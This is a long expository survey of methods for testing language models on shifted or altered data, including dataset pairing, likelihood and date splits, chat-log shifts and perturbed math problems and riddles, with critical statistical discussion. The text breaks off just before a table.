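Writing new test questions takes time, so many testers reuse existing text. One method is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another for the same task. Another is to split a single dataset by some property, such as the length or date of each text, then train on one part and test on the other. Both methods require the tester to control the data for at least one stage of training, so researchers mostly apply them to models they fine-tune themselves.

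Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, used both methods. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell machine-written text from human writing and measured what share of machine-written texts it caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. A detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of the machine-written reviews in its own test set, but only 3.4% of the machine-written texts in MAGE, a mixed collection. The two datasets differ in subject and in the language models that wrote the texts, so the failure could have come from either difference or both. To change only the topic, they also trained on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested on the tenth. The drop was smaller but still substantial. Many of the errors were human texts to which the detector assigned a near-certain probability of being machine-written.

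### How BOSS pairs datasets

A tester who pairs datasets has to decide which ones to pair. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, found that the shifts in earlier studies were mostly too mild to be informative. They proposed a selection protocol and used it to build BOSS, which covers five tasks. For each task, the tester

1. chooses a large and varied dataset for training;
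2. discards candidate test sets that are too similar to the training set or to each other;
3. trains a model and keeps the candidates on which its score drops sharply.

For sentiment analysis, the training set was Amazon product reviews. The candidate test sets included IMDb and SST, both drawn from film reviews. Their embedding similarity was 84.62 out of 100, so including both would add little variety. The table shows the accuracy of T5, an early Google model, after fine-tuning on the Amazon reviews.

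| Test set | Kind of text | Accuracy (%) | Change from Amazon (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 90.94 | – |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 92.69 | +1.75 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 75.16 | −15.78 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 49.90 | −41.04 |
| DynaSent | Sentences, some written to fool classifiers | 47.38 | −43.56 |

BOSS includes the last three as its out-of-distribution tests. IMDb would have been a poor choice, because the model did slightly better on it than on the product reviews.

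IMDb and SST also show that embedding similarity is a poor guide to difficulty. They are close in meaning, but the model's accuracy on them differs by more than 17 points. The second step of the protocol therefore helps avoid repetition, but the third is needed to determine whether a test is hard.

Scores on the other four tasks fell sharply too. A model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 89.40% on MNLI's test set, 63.32% on the NLI dataset WANLI, 37.06% on questions about contracts, and 36.19% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool NLI models. A model fine-tuned on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD scored 93.14 on SQuAD and 37.47 on SearchQA.

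Yuan and colleagues then tested whether models with better in-distribution scores also did better out of distribution. In reading comprehension, out-of-distribution scores rose slowly at first and much faster once in-distribution scores passed a certain point. In NLI, they first fell and then rose. The researchers suggest that middling models get better at spotting word overlap, which hurts them on the new data, while stronger models learn the actual task. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits what HANS showed about BERT. In toxicity detection, the better a model did on ordinary comments, the worse it did on comments altered to mislead classifiers.

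They also tested five training methods meant to make models more robust. The most successful, FreeLB, beat ordinary fine-tuning on more than half the datasets, but no method helped on every dataset within a task.

BOSS results are harder to interpret for large pretrained models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, scored 85.63% on Amazon and 74.46% on DynaSent without any examples. It did worse than the fine-tuned T5 on Amazon, the in-distribution dataset, and far better on DynaSent, the out-of-distribution one. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was not fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, so DynaSent was not out of distribution in the same sense for both models. Yuan and colleagues concede that nobody knows which of their datasets are new to large models. They regard only a shift in time as confirmed for such models.

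### Choosing tests because a model fails them

In the third step of the protocol, a tester who keeps only the datasets on which one model does badly builds that model's weaknesses into the test. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, discuss the same problem in tests made by removing every question that is easy for a particular model. Such tests disadvantage that model relative to others and may cover only the few skills it lacks.

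The problem is probably milder in BOSS, because it selects whole datasets rather than single questions. But the average drop on BOSS still doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose with a typical change of dataset, since the protocol deliberately removed the harmless changes. Godbole and Jia point out that a large drop may also be weak evidence about the model, because the new domain may require skills that nobody could learn from the training data.

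A tester can reduce these problems by using one family of models to select the datasets and reporting results for other families. Publishing the scores on the rejected datasets would also help, because readers could then see how unusual the chosen ones are.

### Test sets expire

A test that was hard when it was published may not stay hard. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked this for the tests that researchers were using. They went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test sets. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets.

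For 14 of the 101 pairs, at least one model scored over 90% in distribution and lost no more than three percentage points out of distribution. For example, the largest T5 model, fine-tuned on short excerpts from film reviews, scored 96.0% on other such excerpts and 97.5% on Yelp reviews. Gupta and colleagues conclude that further work on these pairs is unlikely to reveal much about robustness. Most of the pairs for checking claims and recognizing paraphrases were still hard, and no reading-comprehension model both scored above 90 in distribution and kept a similar score out of distribution.

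Part of HANS is now too easy to be a useful test. Among the models that were accurate enough in distribution, the best score was 98.9% on the word-overlap part, but only 70.3% on the part for unbroken runs of words and 71.2% on the part for grammatical units. Training data also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest T5 model on WANLI, which they regard as higher in quality than the older NLI datasets, it did not do markedly worse on any part of HANS than in distribution. However, its in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%.

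A test can stop being useful because models have learned the ability it measures or because their pretraining data now include similar text. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Whether a test is still useful also depends on the model, since a small model may fail a test that the best models pass.

Gupta and colleagues also ran two kinds of test that still exposed weaknesses in the models. The first was CheckList's set of 53 tests for recognizing duplicate questions. All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but one got only 51% on CheckList. No model reached 95% on even half of the tests, and on seven tests no model exceeded 60%. Larger models generally did better, though on several tests accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next.

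The second used contrast sets. The researchers gave eight worked examples to Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and measured its all-variant accuracy (which they call consistency), the share of sets in which it answered every question correctly. This was much lower than its accuracy on the original questions alone. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first did not raise all-variant accuracy on any dataset.

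The audit also found faults in some tests. Several programs edit a text to make a classifier change its answer, and earlier studies assumed that the correct answer stayed the same. According to GPT-4, three of the five programs in the study changed the correct answer in about 40% of their MNLI edits. By the usual measure, one program changed a GPT-2 model's answer on 94.9% of MNLI examples. The figure fell to 6% after the researchers excluded edits that changed the correct answer or that a simple detector could spot.

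These models are all old now, so the list of 14 is mainly of historical interest. The lesson for anyone using an out-of-distribution test today is to run the strongest comparable models on it first, because a higher score on an expired test does not show that a new method improves robustness.

### Splits by length and by likelihood

Splitting one dataset avoids some of the confusion that comes with pairing two datasets, because the same people usually collected and labeled all of it. The simplest property to split on is length. Godbole and Jia put the longest questions in the test set of SPIDER, a dataset for translating English questions into database queries. A T5 model scored 50.0% on this split, compared with 78.6% on a random split.

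Length doesn't always matter this much. In one task in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), by Søgaard and colleagues, a BERT classifier made 52% fewer errors than random guessing on the standard split and 55% fewer on a split by length. On a split that put sentences with rare words in the test set, it made only 34% fewer.

Godbole and Jia's own method, likelihood splits, looks for unusual texts in general. The score of a text x is the sum of the log probabilities that a language model gives its tokens:

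s(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

The texts with the lowest scores go into the test set and the rest go into the training set. The researchers argue that a reliable system trained on common phrasings must also handle rare ones, because no training set can contain them all.

They computed the scores with GPT-2, usually after fine-tuning it on the same dataset. They divided the data into three parts and scored each part with a copy fine-tuned on the other two, so that no copy scored its own training texts. To avoid other shifts, they swapped examples between SPIDER's training and test sets until every database command in the test set also appeared in training. In SNLI, they split the examples for each label separately, which prevents label shift.

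Every additional token lowers the score, so a plain likelihood split also tends to put long texts in the test set. To control for length, the researchers made a second split by grouping texts of similar length and taking the least likely ones from each group.

| Dataset and model | Random split | Least likely texts | Least likely texts of each length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER, T5 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 71.3 |
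| SNLI, RoBERTa-large | 90.5 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), RoBERTa-large | 84.4 | 79.3 | 78.9 |

On SPIDER, about two-fifths of the drop disappeared when length was held constant. On SNLI the drop got larger, so length cannot explain it.

This method uses a model to choose the test, so the test might be biased against that model. Godbole and Jia checked this by fine-tuning GPT-2 for the database task as well. GPT-2 scored 9.3 points below T5 on the random split and between 8.1 and 11.6 points below it on eight versions of the likelihood split. This is good evidence that the splits aren't strongly biased against GPT-2, though the gap widened in some versions.

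A drop in performance on a likelihood split is hard to explain. The researchers found rare words, complicated sentences and complicated queries among the unlikely examples, and any of these could cause errors. They also say that none of their examples are truly out of distribution, because all were collected in the same way. That is true of the dataset as a whole, but after the split, the test texts are less probable than the training texts in a way that the tester has stated and measured, which is enough under the definition used here.

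### Making the two parts as different as possible

Instead of choosing a property, a tester can have a program look for the split that makes the training and test data most different. Søgaard and colleagues recommend such "adversarial" splits, alongside splits by properties such as length, because random ones overestimate how well a model will do on new data. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one collection into the other:

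W(P, Q) = min_γ E_(x, y)∼γ [d(x, y)]

Here d(x, y) is the distance between a training text x and a test text y, E is the average, and γ is a way of matching the training texts with the test texts. For example, suppose d is the difference in length, the training texts have 5 and 7 words, and the test texts have 15 and 17. In the best matching, the texts in each pair differ by 10 words, so W is 10.

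The result depends on how the tester represents the texts. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) studied programs that divide words into meaningful parts, such as "un-" and "-ing", and measured the distance between the frequencies of those parts. For most tasks, researchers represent texts with embeddings.

But the test set that differs most from the training data isn't necessarily the hardest. In *Splytters*, Larson and Shah (2026) present a software library with 31 ways of splitting data and compare several of them by training simple classifiers on fixed embeddings of the texts. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was on each split than on a random one, with every class weighted equally.

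| What goes into the test set | TREC (types of question) | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts farthest from the average text | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 |
| One side of the cut that leaves the two parts least similar | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 |
| Whole clusters of similar texts | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| Texts whose label is unusual for their cluster, plus their neighbors | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 |
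| Texts chosen to maximize a statistical distance (MMD) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The split in the last row is the closest to the idea of maximal difference, and it reduced accuracy the least. But MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between two distributions differently from the Wasserstein distance, and the program only approximates the maximum MMD. So the result doesn't establish how splits based on the Wasserstein distance would perform.

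The second row shows zero because the two parts of SST-2 differed mainly in length, and the classifier was about equally accurate on short and long sentences. Training sentences averaged 7.2 words and test sentences 15.3. A program could still tell the two parts apart almost perfectly, so Larson and Shah recommend reporting both how different the parts are and how accurate the model is on each.

The fourth row is the most relevant to shortcuts. If most texts in a cluster are positive, belonging to that cluster is a cue for "positive", and the split puts the exceptions in the test set. A cue familiar from training is then misleading in the test set, as in HANS, but nobody has to write new sentences or know what the cue is.

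Scores on adversarial splits show how a model does in a bad case, and how bad the case is depends on the method of splitting. They don't estimate how the model will do in use. *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (2022) warns that these scores aren't directly comparable with scores on random splits, because the test sets are as different from the training sets as the researchers could make them.

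### Splits by date

A split by date is the most realistic of these, since people train models on older text and use them on newer text. Søgaard and colleagues trained three text-generation models on text from different years and tested them all on text from 2004. The model trained on text from 1999 to 2003 scored 0.413 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an output shares with a reference text. The model trained on text from 1994 to 1998 scored 0.346, and the one trained on a random half of the text from the whole decade scored 0.409.

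Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied the effect in pretraining. They took three large collections of web text and trained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on each year. Let L(s, t) be the error of the model trained on year s when it predicts text from year t. Some years may be harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the error of a model trained on the test year itself:

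ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This excess error grew steadily with the gap between the years compared. It was larger for models predicting later text, which is what users need, than for models predicting earlier text. Part of the change comes from how the text was collected rather than from how people write. For instance, the number of websites in the collections jumped in 2017, when the organization that gathers the text widened its search.

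They also looked at how scores vary with the date of the test material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in the summer of 2026 and since overtaken by stronger ones, did worse on newer material when predicting scientific citations but better on newer material when answering questions about news articles. The news articles date from 2007 to 2020, long before these models came out, so the news trend can't be explained by some articles being written before training and others after.

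In both tests, last year's score was the best single predictor of this year's, and older scores were progressively worse. Thomas and colleagues found the same with 19 open models on 12 datasets, most from specialized fields such as medicine, law, patents and computer security. Using only the latest year's score instead of the average over all earlier years reduced the prediction error by about a third. Averages can also hide that one model is better on older material and another on newer material.

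The researchers tested whether newer training data help a model classify the underlying cause of a software vulnerability from its description. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on either examples from all earlier years or the same number from only the latest year. Using only the latest year raised accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities by an average of 2.63 points. When they trained models further on medical abstracts, the most recent year was always the best choice for predicting the next, but with scientific preprints from arXiv, this was true in only 12 of 18 cases.

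These effects are small compared with the drops in BOSS, although the measures differ. They are small partly because nobody selected the years for their difficulty.

### LENS: dividing the records of a chat service

All the tests so far use datasets that somebody collected for research or took from published text. Records of what people type into a chatbot are closer to actual use. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, built a test called LENS from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. In exchange for free access, the users agreed to let researchers use their conversations. The researchers kept about 479,000 opening prompts classified as English, with the first reply to each, and divided them in three ways:

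- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date into twelve equal parts, which they call months. A model trained on everything up to one month then answered prompts from a later month.
- **User group.** They grouped users by when they first appeared (early, middle or late) and by how many prompts they sent per day (few, some or many). One of the nine groups was too small to use. A model trained on one group answered prompts from another.
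- **Region.** They used nine places with enough data, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. A model trained on one place answered prompts from another.

This produced 192 settings, each pairing a set of training prompts with different test prompts. The researchers fine-tuned three models on each of the 27 distinct training sets, for a total of 81 fine-tuned models. The three were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion, all long superseded. Most training sets had 10,000 prompts, but those for regions had 5,000.

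To measure the effect of a shift, they compared each model with a matched model that had the same starting point and training method. The matched model's training prompts came from the same group as the test prompts, but no prompt was in both sets. For example, they compared a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California with a model trained on other prompts from California. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The table gives averages over the three models.

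| Division | Settings | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost to matched model | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

For comparison, random samples of all the prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.96, where 1 means identical.

The "73% average loss" in the study's summary is the average share of comparisons that a model lost to its matched rival, not a fall in accuracy. It doesn't show whether the model's answers were terrible or only slightly worse nearly every time. The average also combines divisions with very different results. Excluding ties, models trained on older prompts lost only about 54% of the comparisons, although they tended to lose more often as the gap in time grew.

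The models lost much more often across user groups and regions than across time, and the amount of measured shift doesn't explain the difference. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different times, but the models lost twice as often. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the loss rate was 77% rather than 44%.

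One likely reason is the design of the comparison. In the time settings, the matched model's training data covered the same months as the other model's, plus some later ones, so the two learned from much the same material. In the other settings, they learned from separate groups. Repetition may also have helped the matched models. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent variations of the same template. The matched model may have trained on a template that reappeared in the test, perhaps from the same person, which would be closer to soft contamination than to understanding a group of users.

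The judge is another source of doubt, because language models acting as judges can favor an answer for being shown first or second. The prompt included an instruction not to do this, but judging every pair twice, with the order reversed, is safer. The study also needed a baseline for the loss rate, like the one it has for MAUVE. If two models trained on different random samples from the same group split their comparisons about evenly, then a loss rate of 87% must come from the shift. Seegmiller and Preum report neither check. Without them, the results are reasonable evidence that the source of the fine-tuning prompts matters, but poor evidence of the size of its effect.

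The researchers also know only partly what changed between the prompts. They read 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to show the contrast. Later prompts tended to be longer, with detailed instructions about format. Some differences between regions were cultural, but the language filter had missed a Paris prompt written in French, so the regional shift may partly be a shift in language.

The findings from LENS may not carry over to the large models that most people use. LENS tests small models after light fine-tuning on a narrow set of prompts, much as a company might adapt an open model to its own customers. The developer of a general chatbot can train on prompts from many regions and kinds of user, so its data would leave out few of these groups. Pretraining had probably made the prompts fairly familiar even to the small models, since after fine-tuning these models predicted prompts from other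 times and user groups about as well as randomly chosen ones. The shift in LENS is therefore mainly between the fine-tuning and test data. A developer with access to the records could check for such a shift by repeating the comparison on its own users.

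## What happens when familiar problems are altered?

The prompts in LENS differed in topic, length, format and sometimes language, so it is hard to tell which difference made a model do worse. The cause is easier to identify when a tester changes one detail of a question the model has probably seen before and compares its answers to the two versions.

### How to alter a question

The tester

1. picks a base item, preferably one that the model can complete from its opening words;
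2. makes one controlled change;
3. works out the new answer with a formula, by running a program or by hand;
4. asks people to check that the variant is clear and the new answer is right;
5. compares the model's answers to each base item and its variants.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. If p is the price per minute for the first m minutes, q is the later price and T is the length of the call, then

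cost = pm + q(T − m)

The numbers above give $31. With p = 0.80, m = 15, q = 0.40 and T = 45, the answer is $24. Templates also need conditions, often that the answer be a whole number. A program checked that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, and the researchers read ten random variants of each. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

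The last step, comparing results item by item, shows more than comparing the two overall scores. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 base items right and 84 of their variants. If it failed six items only in their altered form and none only in their original form, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it failed eight only in their altered form and two only in their original form, the drop would still be six points, but chance would produce a result this lopsided about 11% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, uses only the items that the model got right in one form and wrong in the other.

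Alterations come in four kinds.

| Alteration | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | Ana has three red pens and two blue ones. How many pens? Five. | Joe has three red pens and two blue ones. Five. |
| Small edit that changes the answer | The same question | Ana has three red pens and four blue ones. Seven. |
| Changed fact or rule | How many days are there in three weeks? 21. | On this planet a week has five days. How many days are there in three weeks? 15. |
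| Familiar form, different demand | What has keys but can't open locks? A piano. | What has keys and can open locks? A key ring. |

### Changes that keep the meaning

In *Stress Testing Generalization* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues made one option in a multiple-choice question longer than the others. (They published the study that November as *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types*.) They instructed GPT-4o to write the longer options without hinting at the answer. In a question about the capital of France, for example, "Paris" became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The table shows accuracy on the MMLU exam for four of the seven models.

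| Model | Original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

These results are convincing because scores rose when the right option was longer and fell when a wrong option was longer. If longer options had only made the questions harder, scores would not have risen. The researchers also checked 100 rewritten questions by hand and found a problem in only one. The models evidently tended to choose longer options, though this tendency was much weaker in the best model, which lost only 1.9 points when a wrong option was longer.

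The same study's largest drop for GPT-4o is less convincing. The researchers replaced each multiple-choice question with two statements, one true and one false, and counted the model as correct only if it judged both correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.7% to 59.5%. Random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time in both formats, but the new one is harder because the model can't find the answer by elimination. In a multiple-choice question, someone unsure whether Canberra is the capital of Australia can still pick it from a list with Berlin, Madrid and Rome, because the other options are clearly wrong.

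Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini replace irrelevant nouns in GSM8K problems, such as the names of people and animals. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 79.5%. But when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only names, using common ones, the models' scores stayed much closer to their scores on the original problems. The choice of replacements may explain the difference, because Zhao's team asked for "imaginative" ones. Qwen2.5 7B scored 83.5% on the original problems, 82.0% when the new words were close in meaning to the old ones, and 70.7% when they were distant. Distant replacements can make a problem odd or even faulty, so some of that drop may be due to flaws introduced by the rewriting.

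These models are all old now, and none used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Newer models seem less affected by harmless rewording. *TEMPER* (2026) reworded quantitative problems in emotional language, and accuracy fell by 1% to 3% for GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. None of these drops was statistically significant, but each comparison used only 200 to 400 problems, and accuracy on the original problems was above 94%. A 2% drop on 300 problems is a net loss of six correct answers, which may or may not be significant, as the McNemar example showed. The results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

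Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy far more. Mirzadeh and colleagues' GSM-NoOp questions include a statement that sounds relevant but isn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Compared with similar questions without the extra statement, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini, from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, and from 92.7% to 77.4% for the early reasoning model o1-preview. Most of the models tested did no better when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement.

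These drops are too large to be noise, but some of the questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the answer in the key, but people rarely add a condition unless they think it matters, so a reader could reasonably compare only the food that is left. The study gives no human scores, which would have shown how many of the errors came from questions like this.

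### Small edits that change the answer

Contrast sets, on which Flan-T5 had such low all-variant accuracy, date from 2020, when Matt Gardner and colleagues had experts on ten language datasets edit some of the test questions by hand. For example, an editor might change "clever and moving" in a film review to "clever but unmoving". Models of the time did up to 25% worse on the edited questions.

Hand edits are slow, and the editors may choose changes they expect models to struggle with. Templates avoid both drawbacks. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each of their 100 problems, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models. Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

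| Model | 100 original problems | 5,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 |

The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had been in the training data. They also hypothesized that the language models of 2024 could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training. This second claim is much stronger than the table supports, because the new names and numbers did not affect GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study.

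### Were GSM-Symbolic's drops larger than chance?

The dispute over these results is mainly about how certain the scores on the 100 original problems are. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets of 100 and tested whether the 50 scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. Phi-3.5-mini's score, for example, fell by 5.9 points. Its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.38, so the standard error of their average is 3.38/√50, or about 0.48 points. The drop is about 12 times the standard error, so it looks like very strong evidence of a real decline.

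But the original score is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 questions. Its standard error is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. When both sources of uncertainty are included, the drop is only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued for a test of this second kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they don't believe that extensive statistical testing would add much to their paper.

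The second test has a weakness too. It treats the originals and the variants as unrelated, although each variant has a matching original that is about equally hard. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a model that takes the matching into account:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + bV + u_t

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u_t represents how easy template t is. If b is negative, the model does worse on variants than on originals from the same template. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted this equation 2,000 times, each time with a random selection of templates.

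Eight of the 20 open models retested showed a significant effect. If the alterations made no difference, chance would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so eight are hard to attribute to chance. The other 12 models may also have been affected, because a drop of two or three points is difficult to detect with only 100 original problems.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but they had counted digits in the answers rather than in the questions. Długosz's team added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question and controlled for this sum. The effect of the alterations was then no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2, one of the eight, no longer showed a significant drop when it could write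 a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

For these four models, GSM-Symbolic may have measured trouble with larger numbers rather than dependence on familiar questions. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as reasoning errors. This is fair if the aim is to find out why a model fails, but the distinction matters little to a user who needs the right total. For two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. All 20 models tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters and were old by 2026.

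Somewhat newer and larger models still lost accuracy in *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generated variants of GSM8K problems with altered meanings. The drop depended heavily on how strictly the researchers filtered the variants. Grok 3's accuracy fell by 1.1% (not significant) with no filter and by 14.0% (significant) with the strictest one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 2.8% and 12.2%, both significant. A reported drop therefore depends on the choice of variants as well as the model.

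### Alice's brother and rewritten code

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a much simpler problem: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, since Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each one many times.

GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. The researchers ran each version 60 times with each type of prompt. The standard error of a success rate is therefore at most 6.5 percentage points, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The pattern was similar whether the prompt asked the model to think carefully or to give only the answer.

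To test whether part of the problem was too hard, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the family and changed the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. Models did well on these controls, so they seem to be able to handle the arithmetic and the basic family relations. The remaining difficulty is counting Alice among her brother's sisters.

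That doesn't explain why some numbers are so much harder than others. The four versions also differ in whether they mention the brothers or the sisters first, and only one version has a single brother, so the numbers may not be the cause. But none of these differences should matter to someone who understands the problem.

The team's later paper, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better than ordinary ones, but that their success rates still fluctuated strongly between versions of the same problem. Both models have long been surpassed.

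When a tester alters a problem about computer code, they can get the new answer by running the program. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used tests from 14 public Python projects. Each test compares some code's output with an expected value. The researchers hid this value, and the model had to work it out by tracing the code through several files. An AI tool then rewrote the tests, changing only the inputs and expected values, and corrected each expected value until the test passed.

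When given exactly the files they needed, all seven models scored lower on the rewritten tests, by 3.0 to 8.8 points. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. The researchers conclude that the models relied partly on memory.

Two details weaken this conclusion. First, the tool had to design "a more complex test case", including edge cases and different types of data, so the rewritten tests may simply be harder. Second, in another condition, a search program chose the files and often missed some that mattered. Memorized answers should be most useful when the necessary code is missing, yet the gap shrank to 2.5 points or less, and one model's score rose from 34.1% to 34.6%. Greater difficulty seems to explain the gap at least as well as memory does.

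### Changed facts

Replacing the facts in a document tests whether a model can reason from a text without help from what it remembers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones.

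Replacing so much can easily make a text inconsistent. If an article mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. The researchers wrote rules for such cases, kept dates in their original order and had a program find numbers that satisfied all the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them, which took about 200 hours. Almost half of the question–answer pairs needed correction, so using machine-written variants unchecked is risky.

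All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents, but the overall drops were modest, from 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The drop of "up to 15.7%" in the study's summary is for one small model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on one type of question, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 24.8.

The drops were clearest on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, where all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, each a significant drop. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three of the nine models did significantly worse, even though the questions were about the same invented documents. This is some evidence against the objection that invented names make the documents harder to read.

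The models repeated the real-world answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of their errors on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models in some less direct way, but they haven't identified how. One possibility is that a model can catch a misreading of a real document when the result conflicts with what it learned in training, a check it doesn't have for an invented document.

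Models were least accurate when about half the facts in a document were invented. Accuracy fell as the researchers replaced facts up to that point, then partly recovered as they replaced more. A half-true document gives a model more opportunities to confuse the text with what it learned in training.

More reasoning did not remove the gap between real and fictitious documents. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high. The version of OLMo 3 trained to reason step by step did much better on both kinds of document than the version without that training, but its gap was slightly larger. These are small models, and the study did not run the same comparison on Claude.

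### Riddles with the trick removed

Altered riddles test whether a model notices that a familiar question now calls for a different kind of thinking. In a traditional riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. How is that possible? The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday.

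In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, six people each take one of six eggs from a basket, yet one egg is still in it because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

The researchers gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. The researchers also gave three riddles and three altered riddles to each of 100 people, with no time limit. They discarded the few answers from people who already knew the item.

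The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of the original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text. This completion test is a version of the one Wu and colleagues used on MATH-500.

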